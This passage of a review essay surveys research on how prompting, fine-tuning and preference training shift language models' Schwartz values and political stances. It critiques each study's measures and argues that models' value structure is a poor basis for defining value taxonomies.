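In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) looked at ratings instead of activations. They asked four models to judge actions in everyday situations before and after an intervention that promoted or suppressed one of Schwartz's values. The intervention was usually a prompt with a few examples, but they also fine-tuned one model. For each situation, they calculated how much the model's support for every value changed. For example, conformity and tradition would move together if support for conformity rose mostly in the situations where support for tradition rose.

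Chen and Shen call this joint movement a "tax", because a team that wants to change one value ends up changing several. Conformity, tradition and security were often the values most closely tied to the others. These three are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, and Chen and Shen conclude that the circle emerges from the changes alone. They support this with a diagram but don't measure how well the changes fit the circle.

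The values also seem to have moved together only slightly. The overall tax, which is the square root of the sum of the squared correlations between values divided by the square root of ten, was between 0.09 and 0.15 for the prompts. Including each value's correlation with itself would make the tax at least 1, so Chen and Shen presumably left those out. If so, the typical correlation between two different values was only about 0.03 to 0.05.

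"Tax" is also a loaded name for an effect that Schwartz's theory partly predicts. If a model scores higher on security and lower on excitement after training, it has changed as the theory would predict for a person. Chen and Shen call the measure descriptive and set no acceptable level for it.

### Training on survey ratings

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, trained models on survey answers. They wrote 594 short descriptions of Schwartz's ten values and asked three open models to rate them from 1 to 6. For each value, they trained a copy of each model to rate that value's descriptions 1 and keep its usual ratings for the rest.

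On descriptions the models had not seen, ratings of the chosen value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings of the other values changed by only 0.2 to 0.6, so the models had not merely learned to give low ratings.

Nie and colleagues tested whether behaviour changed too, using Reddit posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o had labelled each post with the value at stake and the verdict that someone who cared little about that value would give. The trained models shifted towards that verdict by 5.1, 10.6 and 18.5 per cent on average. The score counts both the probability that verdict gains and the probability the opposite verdict loses, so 18.5 per cent could mean that about nine percentage points moved between them.

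Self-direction, achievement, security, benevolence and universalism all transferred in all three models. Conformity did not transfer in any of them, although its ratings had fallen. Nie and colleagues noticed that three quarters of the conformity descriptions used words of restraint, such as "follow" and "obey", while most other values were more often described as actions. When they rewrote the conformity descriptions as actions, all three models shifted slightly in the expected direction. Rewriting other values as restraint weakened their effects, and for universalism the effect on the Qwen model fell from +14.6 to −11.8 per cent.

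Two sets of descriptions of the same Schwartz value could thus push a model in opposite directions, perhaps partly because rewriting changed the meaning. In one published example, a description of a person who sets their own educational goals was rewritten to describe a person who considers clear personal goals important. The new version puts less emphasis on choosing one's own goals, which is central to self-direction. Even so, the results suggest that a team can't predict the effect of training from a value's name alone.

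### When values shift during training

The order of training also matters. Bhatia and colleagues asked copies of their models, saved at intervals during training, about contested topics and found that supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. In a small Llama model trained on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first 9 per cent of training. The same model trained on Alpaca became more supportive of immigration.

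Preference training on the usual public datasets then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which is fair for most of their results. On climate change, however, support rose by 0.01 with DPO but by 0.27 with SimPO, a related method that doesn't use a frozen copy of the model.

They also created pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training on these pairs with DPO strongly reinforced a stance the model already leaned towards, but moved the model only partway towards a stance it had rarely taken. PPO, an older method that rewards answers according to a separately trained scoring model, hardly changed stances on immigration. The same preferences can therefore have a large effect or almost none, depending on the method and on what the model learned earlier.

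Liu and colleagues' map is a limited guide to a team's own model. They chose pairs with a clear difference in values, and before DPO they fine-tuned the models on examples that avoided the 66 values. Most teams instead start from a model that has already picked up opinions from its instruction data.

### Training effects and human distinctions

There is a good practical reason to base a taxonomy on training effects. Teams use categories to decide how many examples to collect, so if training on tradition raised conformity as much as tradition itself, separate quotas would cost money without giving teams separate control over the two values. Huang and colleagues also argue that AI systems may need value frameworks of their own, and doubt that a model's score for hedonism on a scale designed for humans means much.

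But how a model groups values depends on the model and its training, so it can't settle which differences matter to people. Liu and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warmer made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Warmth and credulity are still different things, so a sensible team would add examples of answers that are both warm and accurate.

The survey research supports this view. Belief in effort and belief in fate group together across countries but are separate among individuals, and researchers don't take the country-level result as proof that a person can't tell them apart. A model is best treated as a third level of analysis. Researchers have to measure its structure directly, since it may not match that of countries or individuals. That structure also changes with the training method and even the wording of the examples, so it is a poor basis for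 lasting definitions.

Training effects are more useful for finding where a model fails to make a distinction that people make. Suppose a team finds that training on tradition also makes its model more conformist. It could keep both labels and collect requests in which the two values conflict. For example, an employee whose manager wants them to work through a religious holiday has to choose between keeping the holiday (tradition) and doing what the manager wants (conformity). If the model still can't separate the two values after training on such requests, the team has found a limitation of its model or its method, which merging the labels would hide.
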